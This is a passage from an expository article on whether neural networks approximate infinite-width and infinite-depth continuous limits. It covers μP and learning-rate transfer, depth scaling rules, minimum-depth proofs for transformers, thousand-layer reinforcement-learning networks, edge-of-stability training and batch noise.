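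On the harder tasks, however, networks of different widths followed the same loss curve only up to a certain point in training, after which the narrower ones fell behind. The wider a network was, the longer it stayed on that curve. So a width that is adequate early in training may be inadequate later.

The team traced part of the gap to the way a task divides into patterns that a network learns at different speeds. In a simplified setting with a frozen kernel, the loss after training time t is

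L(t) = the sum over all patterns of (pattern's share of the task) × e^(−2 × speed × t).

Narrow networks had much the same set of speeds as wide ones, but more of the task lay in the slow patterns. In an invented example, suppose a fast pattern has speed 1 and a slow one has speed 0.01, and the slow pattern holds 10 per cent of the task in a wide network and 15 per cent in a narrow one. At t = 0.1 the two networks' losses differ by about 1 per cent. By t = 5, both have learned the fast pattern and the narrow network's loss is 50 per cent higher. The difference in shares exists from the start, but it has little effect on the total loss until the fast pattern is learned. The kernels of the trained CIFAR-5m networks also had matching speeds and different shares.

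Vyas and colleagues caution that they showed convergence only for a fixed amount of training. If longer training requires more width to converge, a laboratory that increases data and model size together might keep improving its models without getting closer to the infinite-width limit. Simon and colleagues think a theory of such models will probably need a joint limit, in which data and parameters grow together at a fixed ratio. Theorists understand such limits much less well than the infinite-width limit.

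### Why many narrow networks do not add up to a wide one

If a narrow network differs from the infinitely wide one only because of its random starting weights, then averaging the outputs of many narrow networks should cancel those differences, just as pooling many small polls gives the accuracy of a large one. This would be a way to reach the limit with little compute.

Vyas and colleagues tried this. They trained several networks of the same width on the same data in the same order, with different starting weights, and averaged their outputs. The average beat a single narrow network, so some of the error was indeed luck. But most of the benefit came from the first three networks, and the average then levelled off well short of what one wide network achieved. For narrow networks, the error that averaging left behind was much larger than the error it removed, and it was larger still on the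 harder tasks. (With a small dataset full of wrong labels, repeated many times, some averages of narrower networks did beat averages of wider ones.)

The trade-off is also worse than it looks, because in the simplest design four narrow networks have about as many weights as one network twice as wide.

Simon and colleagues describe real networks as "noisy, finite approximations", but the experiment shows that noise accounts for less of the error in narrow networks than a systematic error they all share. The simulated pipe had the same problem. On a grid of 100 cells, the artificial viscosity suppressed the eddies in every run, so averaging a thousand runs would have reduced the noise but still shown smooth flow. The result also counts against the molecular reading, on which extra width would only make networks vary less from run to run.

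Random feature models have an error of this kind that theorists can calculate. In the share s = λ/(λ + γ) that such a model captures of each pattern, γ is the common cutoff, not the output factor used above. For a model of width N, the equations in Simon and colleagues' 2023 paper give

γ = κ / (1 − z/N),

where z is the sum of all the shares and κ comes from the number of examples and the penalty on large weights. A small width raises the cutoff. If z is 50, a width of 100 doubles it, a width of 1,000 raises it by 5 per cent, and a width of 10,000 by half a per cent. A higher cutoff suppresses the faint patterns most, much as artificial viscosity suppresses small eddies, and no amount of averaging lowers it. Earlier work that the paper cites found that the average of many narrow random feature models resembles an infinitely wide model with a larger penalty.

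The same equations explain why wider is always better in these models. Suppose an engineer widens the model and raises the penalty just enough to keep γ where it was. Every share s then stays the same. The error from each pattern is proportional to

(1 − s)² + s(1 − s) × C / (N − Q),

where C is the sum of s(1 − s) over all patterns and Q is the sum of s². The first term is the missing part of the pattern, which has not changed. The second comes from the random choice of features, and it shrinks as N grows. A multiplier in front of the whole expression shrinks too. So for any narrow model there is a wider one that does the same smoothing with less noise, and tuning the penalty can only improve it further.

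The theorem covers every task, which is rare in this field, but it compares models with frozen features only with each other. It does not contradict the experiment in which a classifier of width 128 beat wider ones under the √N rule, because that classifier's features changed during training. No comparable theorem exists for networks that learn features.

### What learning rates show about the speed of convergence

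The study of infinite width also helps engineers choose learning rates. Finding a good learning rate takes many training runs, which is impractical for the largest models. Under ordinary scaling, the best rate shifts as a network widens, so results from small models are misleading. Under μP it stays roughly constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced this practice and argued that μP should be the only scaling rule that allows it, because under μP the network still learns features and every layer moves away from its starting values.

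If the best learning rate stays the same as width grows, that is indirect evidence of convergence. If narrow and wide networks approximate the same infinite one, the curve of loss against learning rate should approach a fixed shape, and its lowest point should stop moving. The lowest point would be unlikely to stay in place if wide networks were doing something entirely different from narrow ones.

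*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gives the first proof of this transfer, for deep networks without the nonlinear rule. In these networks, μP differs from ordinary practice only in the size of the last layer's random starting weights. With a single training example, the output in the infinite-width limit starts at zero, and one step with learning rate η takes it to η × L × q × y, where L is the number of trained layers, q is the average squared size of the input's entries, and y is the right answer. The best learning rate for that step is therefore 1/(L × q), a formula that does not include width. With four layers and q = 1, it is 0.25.

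At finite width n, the best size for the first step differs from this limit by at most order 1/√n. Under ordinary scaling, the best size instead shrinks to zero as the network widens, and under the √N rule with frozen features it grows without bound. Hayou also proved that the best step size converges for any fixed number of steps, but did not establish how fast. In simulations, the best first step approached its limit at about the predicted rate up to a width of 1,024 and then faster, which Hayou could not explain. The proof covers only linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, but small experiments with a nonlinear rule and a more modern optimiser gave similar results.

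μP has a more mixed record in large models. *u-μP* (2024), which proposes a revised version, reports that the original gave diminishing returns at larger widths. With the revision, a model of width 2,048 matched an original μP model of width 4,096, mainly because of a better learning-rate rule for the layer that converts words into numbers. Someone who had tested only the original might have blamed the diminishing returns on width itself rather than on that layer's learning rate. The best learning rate hardly changed with width in these experiments, but it drifted somewhat with depth.

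The convergence of the best learning rate would be of little use if it took a width of a billion. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) therefore compares how fast the best learning rate and the loss converge. A loss curve is nearly flat at its lowest point, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. If the error shrinks like 1/√n as the width n grows, the added loss shrinks like 1/n. The paper calls transfer fast when this added loss vanishes more quickly than the loss gap between a finite network and the infinite one. It proves that this is also the condition under which tuning a small model and transferring the result eventually beats tuning the large model directly.

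The main experiment used four-layer language models trained on Wikitext-103, with widths from 128 to 2,048. The gap in loss shrank as n^−0.52, where n is the width, so halving it took about four times the width. But the learning rate that worked best at width 128 was nearly the best at every larger width. Why would the best learning rate converge so much sooner than the loss?

At each training step, Ghosh and colleagues separated the 60 directions in each weight matrix that changed the loss most from the rest. These leading directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly identical at every width. Almost all of the advantage of wide networks came from the remaining directions, especially late in training, and these hardly affected which learning rate was best. In a separate experiment on images, the part that stayed stable across widths corresponded to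 easy examples, and the part that improved with width corresponded to hard ones.

This explains why transfer works, but it weakens transfer as evidence for the Discretization Hypothesis. A stable learning rate shows that most of what a network learns has converged. It shows little about the hard examples and faint patterns, which any ability unique to large models would probably depend on. The late drift that Vyas and colleagues found is consistent with this, since narrow networks matched wide ones until the easy part of learning was over.

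Fast transfer is not guaranteed either. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the fall in loss was spread over many more directions, and the learning rate from width 128 was no longer good enough for the widest models. The best learning rate also kept drifting with width, even under μP, when a network with one hidden layer was trained to judge whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside or outside a sphere. Doing this task well takes a great many units.

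The oddest case was a task whose answer depends on only a few directions in the input. At a width of 8,192, the best learning rate shifted abruptly, and the value that had suited narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones. Smooth changes in the loss could produce this abrupt shift. If the curve of loss against learning rate has two valleys, and widening the network slowly deepens one relative to the other, the lowest point will jump from the first valley to the second at the width where they are equally deep. The onset of turbulence in a pipe is similar, because it also occurs where two smooth curves cross.

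## Whether extra layers refine a computation or make new ones possible

Units within a layer compute in parallel, but layers run in sequence, so each layer can use the results of earlier ones. Extra layers might therefore divide the same computation into finer steps, or extend it to reach results that a shallow network cannot. Extra steps in a fluid simulation can likewise be used to shorten each time step or to simulate a longer period.

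### Layers as time steps

Simulation programs move a fluid forward in small jumps of time. If g(x) is the rate at which a state x changes, the simplest scheme, Euler's method, repeats the update

new x = x + Δt × g(x).

A residual network has the same form. Let h be the list of numbers entering a layer and F(h) the correction that the layer adds to it. If the network has L layers and divides every correction by L, then each layer computes

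new h = h + (1/L) × F(h).

A residual network that multiplies each of its L layers' corrections by 1/L is applying Euler's method with a time step of 1/L, so it covers one unit of time however many layers it has. Suppose that every layer's correction before scaling equals its input, F(h) = h, and that the network starts from 1. One layer gives 2, ten give 2.594, and a hundred give 2.705, so in this example extra layers only bring the output closer to the infinitely deep network's 2.718.

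The comparison works only if neighbouring layers do similar things, so that their corrections add up to a smooth motion. Before training they don't, because each layer has its own random weights and the corrections point in unrelated directions. L corrections of size 1 therefore partly cancel and add up to only about √L. Dividing each correction by L shrinks the total to about 1/√L, so a very deep untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged. Training pushes the layers in coordinated directions, and their small changes add up to a smooth flow. If the network divides by √L instead, the random corrections add up to about 1 at any depth. The state then changes randomly from layer to layer, and the limit is a diffusion process.

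*On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (Hayou, 2022) proved that untrained networks of fixed width converge to such a diffusion, and simulated the simplest case, a network one unit wide. If the input is 1, each layer multiplies the current value by 1 + z/√L, where L is the number of layers and z is drawn anew from a bell curve. In the limit, the logarithm of the output follows a bell curve with mean −½ and variance 1. Across 5,000 simulated networks, this prediction was close at 50 and 100 layers but poor at 5. Large language models have about a hundred layers, so an infinite-depth theory could plausibly describe them.

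In a plain network, where each layer replaces its input, the infinite limit can also depend on whether width or depth grows faster. If width goes to infinity first and depth second, the network's representations of any two inputs become perfectly correlated, so they no longer distinguish the inputs. Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that suitably scaled residual networks avoid this. Before training, the similarity between their representations of two inputs approaches the same value whether width or depth grows first, or both grow together. This removes one ambiguity about the continuous limit for untrained networks, but leaves open whether to divide each layer's contribution by the depth L or by √L.

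### Choosing between the smooth flow and the diffusion

Simon and colleagues write that it is "not yet clear" which of the two depth limits matters more. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence so far in *Don't be lazy*. They trained transformers under both rules and under ordinary μP, which has no depth factor.

They explain with a toy calculation what a network loses under 1/√depth. Let a layer's correction be w₂ × w₁ × h, divided by L^α, where α is 1 for the smooth flow and ½ for the diffusion. If a training step increases both weights by δ, their product changes by

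(w₁ + w₂) × δ + δ².

The first term comes from changing the weights separately, and the δ² term from changing them together. For training to be stable yet effective, each layer should change the output by about 1/L, which requires δ to be about L^(α−1). Under the 1/depth rule, δ is about 1 at any depth, so both terms matter. Under 1/√depth, δ is about 1/√L, so the joint term is about a tenth of the separate one at 100 layers and disappears in the limit. Each layer then responds to training as if it were linear in its weights. The network loses part of what makes feature learning powerful, much as a network under the √N rule for width loses feature learning altogether.

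The experiments matched the calculation. Dey and colleagues varied depth from 2 to 128 layers and trained each model on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best size for the starting weights stayed the same across depths only under the 1/depth rule. When models used the settings that suited two layers, deeper ones reliably reached a lower loss only under this rule. The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert words to numbers and back.

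| Scaling of each layer | Loss with 32 layers, width 1,984 | Loss with 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| None (μP) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√depth | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/depth | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Training with the 1/depth rule took 11.8 per cent less computation than μP to reach the same loss in the 32-layer model, and 34.4 per cent less in the 179-layer one. The 1/√depth rule did worse than using no depth factor. Greg Yang and others had earlier argued that 1/√depth works best in practice, but this comparison in transformers clearly favours the 1/depth rule, which gives the smooth flow.

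Even under the better rule, the 179-layer model did worse than the 32-layer one. This doesn't count against the Discretization Hypothesis, because the two models have about the same number of parameters, so the deeper one had to be much narrower. Likewise, an engineer with a fixed amount of compute can't take finer time steps without making the grid coarser. Adding layers without narrowing the network is a fairer test, and in that test the loss fell.

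Having two limits is a more serious difficulty, because an 80-layer network belongs both to the family that approaches the flow and to the family that approaches the diffusion. Dividing each layer's correction by √80 is the same as dividing it by 80 and then making it about nine times larger. The network alone therefore doesn't determine which limit it approximates, and the two limits differ in quality. As a network deepens toward the diffusion limit, it gradually loses the joint changes to its weights, so at some depth adding layers might make it worse.

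A defender of the hypothesis can choose the smooth flow, just as μP was the natural choice for width. That is reasonable only if the choice follows a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise the defender could blame every failure on the wrong limit, and no experiment could refute the hypothesis. Dey and colleagues offer such a rule. It requires every layer to keep learning nonlinearly at any width and depth, which anyone can check by calculation before training a network. But they devised the rule after seeing which scaling worked, so it still needs to be shown to work on new designs.

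### What language models do with their layers

If a deep network approximates a smooth flow, then a layer a third of the way up a shallow model and a layer a third of the way up a deep one correspond to the same time in that flow and should hold similar information. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with two Qwen 2.5 models, which have 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear formula to predict the large model's internal state from the small model's. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should have had no good match in the small one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best throughout the models, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one.

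Most of their other experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer language model, on ten randomly chosen math word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' corrections changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed many of them substantially. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction just as strongly, but it hardly changed what later layers did and had almost no effect on how the model processed later words. The second half seems to adjust the next-word probabilities without producing intermediate results for other layers to build on. Consistent with this, when the team converted the internal state into a prediction at each layer, the top five candidate words began to match the final ones from about the middle of the network.

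The model did not appear to use more layers for harder problems. Its depth score, the average position of its layers weighted by how much each one influences later processing, stayed flat as mathematics problems became harder and as questions required chaining more facts together. In a simple arithmetic problem, the model did not process later steps of the sum in later layers.

Simon and colleagues also mention that each layer of a language model cuts a measure of prediction error by about the same factor. If 40 layers reduce this error a hundredfold in total, each layer leaves 89 per cent of the error remaining from the layer before. If 80 layers went through the same process in finer steps, each would leave 94 per cent.

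These results favour refinement, but they don't rule out that extra layers make new computations possible. A linear formula can predict most of a large model's internal state and still miss a small part that matters for hard problems. Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern with width, where wide networks gained mainly on hard examples. The two Qwen models also differ in more than depth. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on a broad test of knowledge but harmed its mathematics.

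The most important exception comes from their own experiments, in which small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems did use later layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the wording of the questions as well. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly failed to produce it. The flat depth scores may therefore reflect what models learn from ordinary text rather than what extra layers can do.

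### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Some tasks provably need more than a shallow network. The simplest is to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report the symbol that followed it. For example, after "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Marie", the answer is "Curie". Researchers call a part of a transformer that does this an induction head, and they are common in trained language models.

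In a transformer, each position in the text holds its own list of numbers. An attention head lets a position take a weighted average of information from other positions, giving more weight to those that match what it is looking for. Consider the nine-letter text

D E C D B C A B A.

Suppose a sequence of letters ends in A, and the previous A, at position 7, is followed by B. Two layers are enough for a transformer to predict B as the next letter by copying what followed the previous A. In the first layer, every position copies the letter to its left, so position 8 holds both its own letter, B, and the A before it. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position with A on its left, which is position 8, and copies B. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one attention head each can do this.

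With only one layer, the last position attends to earlier positions before any of them has information about its neighbour. It can find the earlier A, but that position does not yet contain the letter that follows. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this intuition into a short proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose Alice has a list of k zeros and ones, and Bob wants to know the digit at one place in the list. Alice can send Bob one message but does not know which place he wants. The message must contain at least k bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message and Bob would get some digit wrong for one of them.

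Now put Alice's digits into a text, with one of Bob's symbols before each digit. Bob uses a question mark before the digit of interest and a zero everywhere else, then adds another question mark at the end. The induction task's answer for that last question mark is exactly the digit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head gives the last position a weighted average, and Alice can work out the digits' contribution to it without knowing where Bob's question mark is. Alice sends that contribution, Bob adds the rest, and Bob can read off the answer. The length of the message is proportional to

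number of heads × numbers held at each position × bits per number.

This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, it only has to grow like the logarithm of the length. For a text of a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, the product must be at least about a million with one layer but only about 20 with two. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that small one-layer transformers also cannot check whether brackets match in long texts.

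Only an impossibility proof of this kind establishes a minimum depth. A task with a known three-layer solution may also have a two-layer one. For example, researchers used three layers to build induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding symbols, until *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) showed how to do it with two.

Repeating the lookup makes the task harder. In the nine-letter text, the last A leads to the B at position 8. The previous B is at position 5, followed by C at position 6. The previous C leads to D at position 4, and the previous D leads to E at position 2, so the answer after four hops is E. The network can use fewer layers than hops, because every position can do its own lookup at the same time.

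| Starting position | After one hop | After two hops | After four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (A) | 8 (B) | 6 (C) | 2 (E) |
| 8 (B) | 6 (C) | 4 (D) | none |
| 6 (C) | 4 (D) | 2 (E) | none |
| 4 (D) | 2 (E) | none | none |

Two layers fill in the one-hop column. Position 8 then already points to position 6, so the next layer copies that pointer to position 9. One more layer moves position 9's pointer from position 6 to position 2. Each extra layer doubles the number of hops, so k hops need about log₂ k + 2 layers, rounded down, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They also showed that narrow transformers cannot use many fewer layers when the number of hops grows with the length of the text, assuming a well-known conjecture about how quickly parallel computers can distinguish one large ring of points from two smaller rings.

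Trained networks follow the same rule. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on texts of 100 symbols, with up to 16 hops. Networks with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five handled up to 8, and those with six handled up to 16. The attention patterns closely resembled the pointers in the shortcut, and the rule also held in wider networks. This is good evidence that extra layers can make a new computation possible in practice, not only in theory.

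The shortcut also makes Llama's flat depth score weaker evidence against multi-step computation. With the shortcut, going from two hops to four takes only one extra layer, which would be hard to notice in the average position of influence across 80 layers. However, questions about facts that a model has memorised may not allow the same shortcut.

These minimum depths apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning passes each new word through all the layers again, so it can do one hop at a time and write down the result. Sanford and colleagues proved that a small one-layer transformer needs at least k written steps for k hops on a long enough text. Today's reasoning models can make up for missing layers in this way, but they take longer.

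### Networks with a thousand layers

The most striking reports of new behaviour from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robot arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoid figures, without demonstrations or rewards for partial progress. An actor network chose the movements, and a critic network learned to judge which movements would lead to a given goal. The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal.

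| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaching a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers for the ant in the large maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze, where scores kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers. (In the largest network, only the critic had 1,024 layers, because training became unstable when the actor had more than 512.) Behaviour also changed with depth. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the goal, and with 16 layers it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, it still tended to collapse at the wall with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to vault over the wall, or to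 sit on top and wriggle across.

Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. In all three tasks where the team compared them, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers at a width of 256 improved performance more than widening a 4-layer network to 2,048. In a maze, the 4-layer critic rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall stood in the way, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridors.

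The experiments suggest that vaulting depends on training data as well as depth, so unlike the four-hop lookup, it may not simply require a minimum number of layers. These robots gather their own training data, so a slightly better network explores more of the maze, learns from the better data and explores further. This feedback could turn a small advantage into a large one. To separate the effects of depth and data, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped in its own right, but only with good data, which took a deep network to collect. In the comparison with fluids, adding layers made the network finer and changed the flow at the same time.

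The gains also depended on the training method. Three standard methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers. One of these methods, SAC, used networks of ordinary size and still did at least as well as the 64-layer networks in both humanoid mazes. So scoring well in those mazes does not require 64 layers, which is closer to the depth at which one particular method began to succeed. When training used fixed datasets, deeper networks did much worse in two of three tests.

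The jumps also do not establish a break. Because the team doubled the depth each time, a steep but smooth rise between 4 and 8 layers would look the same as a sudden one. The networks also had no depth factor, so extra layers could lengthen the computation as well as refine it. Repeating the experiment with the 1/depth rule would show whether the same behaviours appear when extra layers only make the steps finer.

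### Whether a minimum depth contradicts a continuous limit

A proof that three layers cannot do a four-hop lookup shows that a coarse network lacks this ability. To contradict the Discretization Hypothesis, it would have to show that the infinitely deep network lacks it too. A minimum depth alone is like the minimum number of cells needed for turbulence to appear in the simulated pipe.

The continuous limit has the ability if a smooth flow can do the work of separate layers, and it probably can. The four-hop lookup has four stages, and a flow could spend a quarter of its time on each. A network with 100 layers would then use about 25 small steps to copy neighbouring letters, 25 for the first lookup, and so on. A network with three layers has too few steps for all four stages. On this account, the minimum depth is the smallest number of steps that approximates the continuous limit closely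 enough to perform the lookup.

However, the flow has only one unit of time. Sixteen hops take six stages, so each stage must finish sooner and the corrections must be larger. Under the 1/depth rule, adding layers does not by itself speed up the flow, so the extra speed has to come from larger weights. A faster flow needs finer steps to follow accurately, just as a higher Reynolds number needs a finer grid. Longer chains of lookups would keep raising the depth required, and no depth would be enough for every chain.

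The proofs of a minimum depth assume that width is limited, so that each position holds much less information than the whole text. Sanford and colleagues point out that if a position could hold the entire text, their idealised transformer could gather it all in one position and compute any answer there. The proofs therefore establish a minimum depth only for networks of limited width, and that minimum may disappear as width goes to infinity. Such a wide network might still be impractical to train, so this exception matters more for theory than for engineering.

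A coarse network can do some things that a smooth flow cannot. Suppose a network one unit wide must turn 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. A single layer can do this by adding −2h to its input h. An infinitely deep network that acts as a smooth flow cannot, because the two values would have to meet on the way and would stay equal from then on. This kind of case could refute the hypothesis, but one extra unit of width is enough to remove the single layer's advantage. In two dimensions the values can circle around each other, with each of L layers turning them by 180/L degrees.

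## Whether being finite ever helps a network

Swapping 1 and −1 is too minor an ability to count against the Discretization Hypothesis. Infinite networks with frozen features do perform worse than finite ones, but μP has already addressed that problem. Engineers' training methods provide better candidates for a benefit of being finite. Many researchers have credited large steps and small batches with producing better networks, and a small model sometimes beats a large one when data is scarce. A defender of the hypothesis has to show that each of these benefits is either narrow or available in the limit by other means.

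### Large steps and flat valleys

Suppose the loss in the one-parameter example is Sθ²/2, where S is its curvature. Each update with step size η then multiplies θ by (1 − ηS), and training converges only if S is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At S = 198, each step multiplies θ by −0.98, so the oscillations shrink toward zero. At S = 202, the factor is −1.02, and the oscillations double in size about every 35 steps.

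The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others found that when they computed each step from the whole dataset, the sharpness usually climbed to about 2/η (where η is the learning rate), the level above which one would expect training to fail, and then hovered there. They named this regime the edge of stability.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes one such run, in which an image classifier was trained with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing more and more widely along the most curved direction, until the loss started to rise. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the swings shrank, so training did not diverge. As this cycle repeated, the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over the long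 run.

A simple valley shows why the sharpness falls. Let v be the position along the valley floor and x the distance from the floor, and let the loss be

L = g(v) + ½ × S(v) × x²,

where g is the height of the floor and S is the curvature of the walls. The slope of the loss along the valley is then

g′(v) + ½ × x² × S′(v).

On the floor, x is zero and only the first term counts. When the weights swing from wall to wall, x² is large, and the second term pushes them toward places where the walls are gentler, which reduces the curvature that caused the swings. Alex Damian and others worked out this feedback for general losses in 2023.

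Doubling the step size halves the ceiling on sharpness, from 200 to 100 in this example, so large steps keep a network in flatter regions. Flatter solutions sometimes do better on new examples, although Simon and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. Gradient flow, the limit in which the steps shrink to nothing, has no such ceiling, so finite steps may have a benefit that this most obvious continuous limit lacks.

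The reply of Cohen and colleagues is to construct a better continuous process. Over many swings, the average of x is zero but the average of x² is not. Writing σ² for that average and w for all the weights, they arrive at

dw/dt = −η × [∇L(w) + ½σ² × ∇S(w)].

They call this the central flow. It is gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness, and nobody has to fit the strength of the penalty to the data. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η and would otherwise keep rising, only one value holds it in place:

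σ² = −2 × (∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|².

A more general version handles several directions that reach the threshold together.

The team tested the flow on six kinds of network, including a transformer, using a small set of images and a sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the weights that real gradient descent produced, while plain gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. A continuous process can therefore have the same bias toward flatness as training with finite steps. Cohen and colleagues remark that one could regard the central flow as the "true" training process and gradient descent as a noisy version that takes little compute, which is very close to the Discretization Hypothesis. Gradient descent takes much less compute because simulating the flow requires repeatedly measuring the curvature, which is feasible only for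 small networks.

The swings can even speed up training. RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, takes smaller steps where the loss is more curved. When the team removed the sharpness penalty from RMSProp's central flow, the weights moved into more curved regions and training was slower than with the penalty.

The match between the flow and real training has gaps where the case for finite steps might be strongest. It gets worse as the step size grows, and at very large step sizes real training sometimes diverges midway, which the flow never does. The match is also less reliable for networks whose nonlinear rule has a kink, such as the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. The theory does not yet cover small batches or momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. The experiments did not examine generalisation. Researchers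 are still developing such descriptions, as in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026).

### Noise from small batches

Computing the gradient from a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so engineers estimate it from a batch of examples. The noise in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 6,400 has a tenth of the noise of a batch of 64. With an infinite batch, the noise would disappear. Many practitioners believe that removing it would hurt the network, because experiments have linked small batches to flatter solutions and better results on new examples.

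Those experiments reused the same data many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, asked what happens when a network sees each example only once, as is common for language models. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m and ImageNet and a small language model, GPT-2, on web text. With repeated data, they confirmed the usual belief: runs with little noise led at first but then stalled at a higher loss than noisier runs. With fresh data, the runs with less noise were consistently better after the same number of steps. (For ImageNet, which is too small for this, they approximated fresh data with ten passes over randomly altered images.)

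Noise might still have led the network to a different kind of solution. To check, Vyas and colleagues trained one network with small batches and another with large ones, then switched the first to large batches partway through. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of the network that had used large batches all along, with a delay on web text and without one on CIFAR-5m. Switching from large batches to small ones had the opposite effect. After the switch to large batches reduced the noise, the two networks also produced similar outputs, though their weights did not match. Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy training fluctuates around a "golden path" that noiseless training would follow exactly.

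They prove this for a bowl-shaped loss, where noise leaves the average path unchanged. In the one-parameter example, the expected loss is half the square of θ's mean plus half its variance, so noise can only increase it. Real losses are not bowl-shaped, and in some toy problems noise helps a network escape a bad solution. Fresh data may not make every such aid useless, since the team found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, can help even then.

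Comparing runs after the same number of steps gives large batches an advantage, because they use more data per step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) held the amount of data fixed instead and found that smaller batches did better. Noise need not be the reason, because smaller batches also take more steps to get through the same data. The dataset of 200 million tokens makes about 49,000 passages of 4,096 tokens, so one pass takes about 760 steps with batches of 64 and only 190 with batches of 256. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that halving both the batch size and the learning rate, while doubling the number of steps, leaves the path of training almost unchanged. By that rule, small batches with small steps approximate the same path more finely.

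The rule also suggests that noise can be part of a continuous limit. Theorists often model training with a stochastic differential equation, a continuous process that receives a random push at every instant. The learning rate divided by the batch size sets the strength of the noise. These equations don't capture the edge of stability when the batch is the whole dataset. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore include noise in the ideal system even where it helps, as it often does with repeated data. Noise may not be necessary in those cases either. Vyas and colleagues cite several studies that dispute the need for small batches, including one by Geiping and others, who argue that networks can generalise well without noisy training.

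### When the data runs out

An infinitely large network trained on a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly, including the mistakes. Simon and colleagues point out that this infinite-size limit therefore cannot reproduce the scaling laws that engineers observe as models grow. To reproduce them, data and model size have to grow together, and the result depends on their ratio.

Fitting a straight-line formula shows how this works. Suppose the formula has p adjustable weights, the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and each of the n right answers contains a random error of variance 1. By a standard calculation, those errors add an average of

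p / (n − p − 1)

to the squared error on fresh examples, as long as n is larger than p + 1.

| Weights per example | Added error, 1,000 examples | Added error, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 9.091 | 9.000 |

Making both the model and the dataset a thousand times larger barely changes the error, but changing the ratio between them changes it enormously, so each ratio has its own limit. A description of the infinite network must therefore specify how much data it gets relative to its size. Chinchilla, a widely used recipe for language models, uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a laboratory that follows it is moving toward the limit for that ratio. Width and depth are easier to handle. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* shows that the order in which they are taken to infinity need not matter,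 even during training.

That recipe assumes a supply of new text. Kim and colleagues note that the amount of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation that laboratories use for training grows fourfold. They asked how to train the best model on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each size. This looks like evidence against the hypothesis.

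The advantage disappeared when they also tuned weight decay, which standard practice sets at 0.1. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these settings, every increase in size reduced the loss, and the results fitted

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters for its data as Chinchilla recommends. When the team reused the smallest model's weight decay at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily. Simon and colleagues' theorem for random feature models likewise requires the best settings at every width. The smaller network had won because its rival was badly tuned.

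### Many finite models against one infinite one

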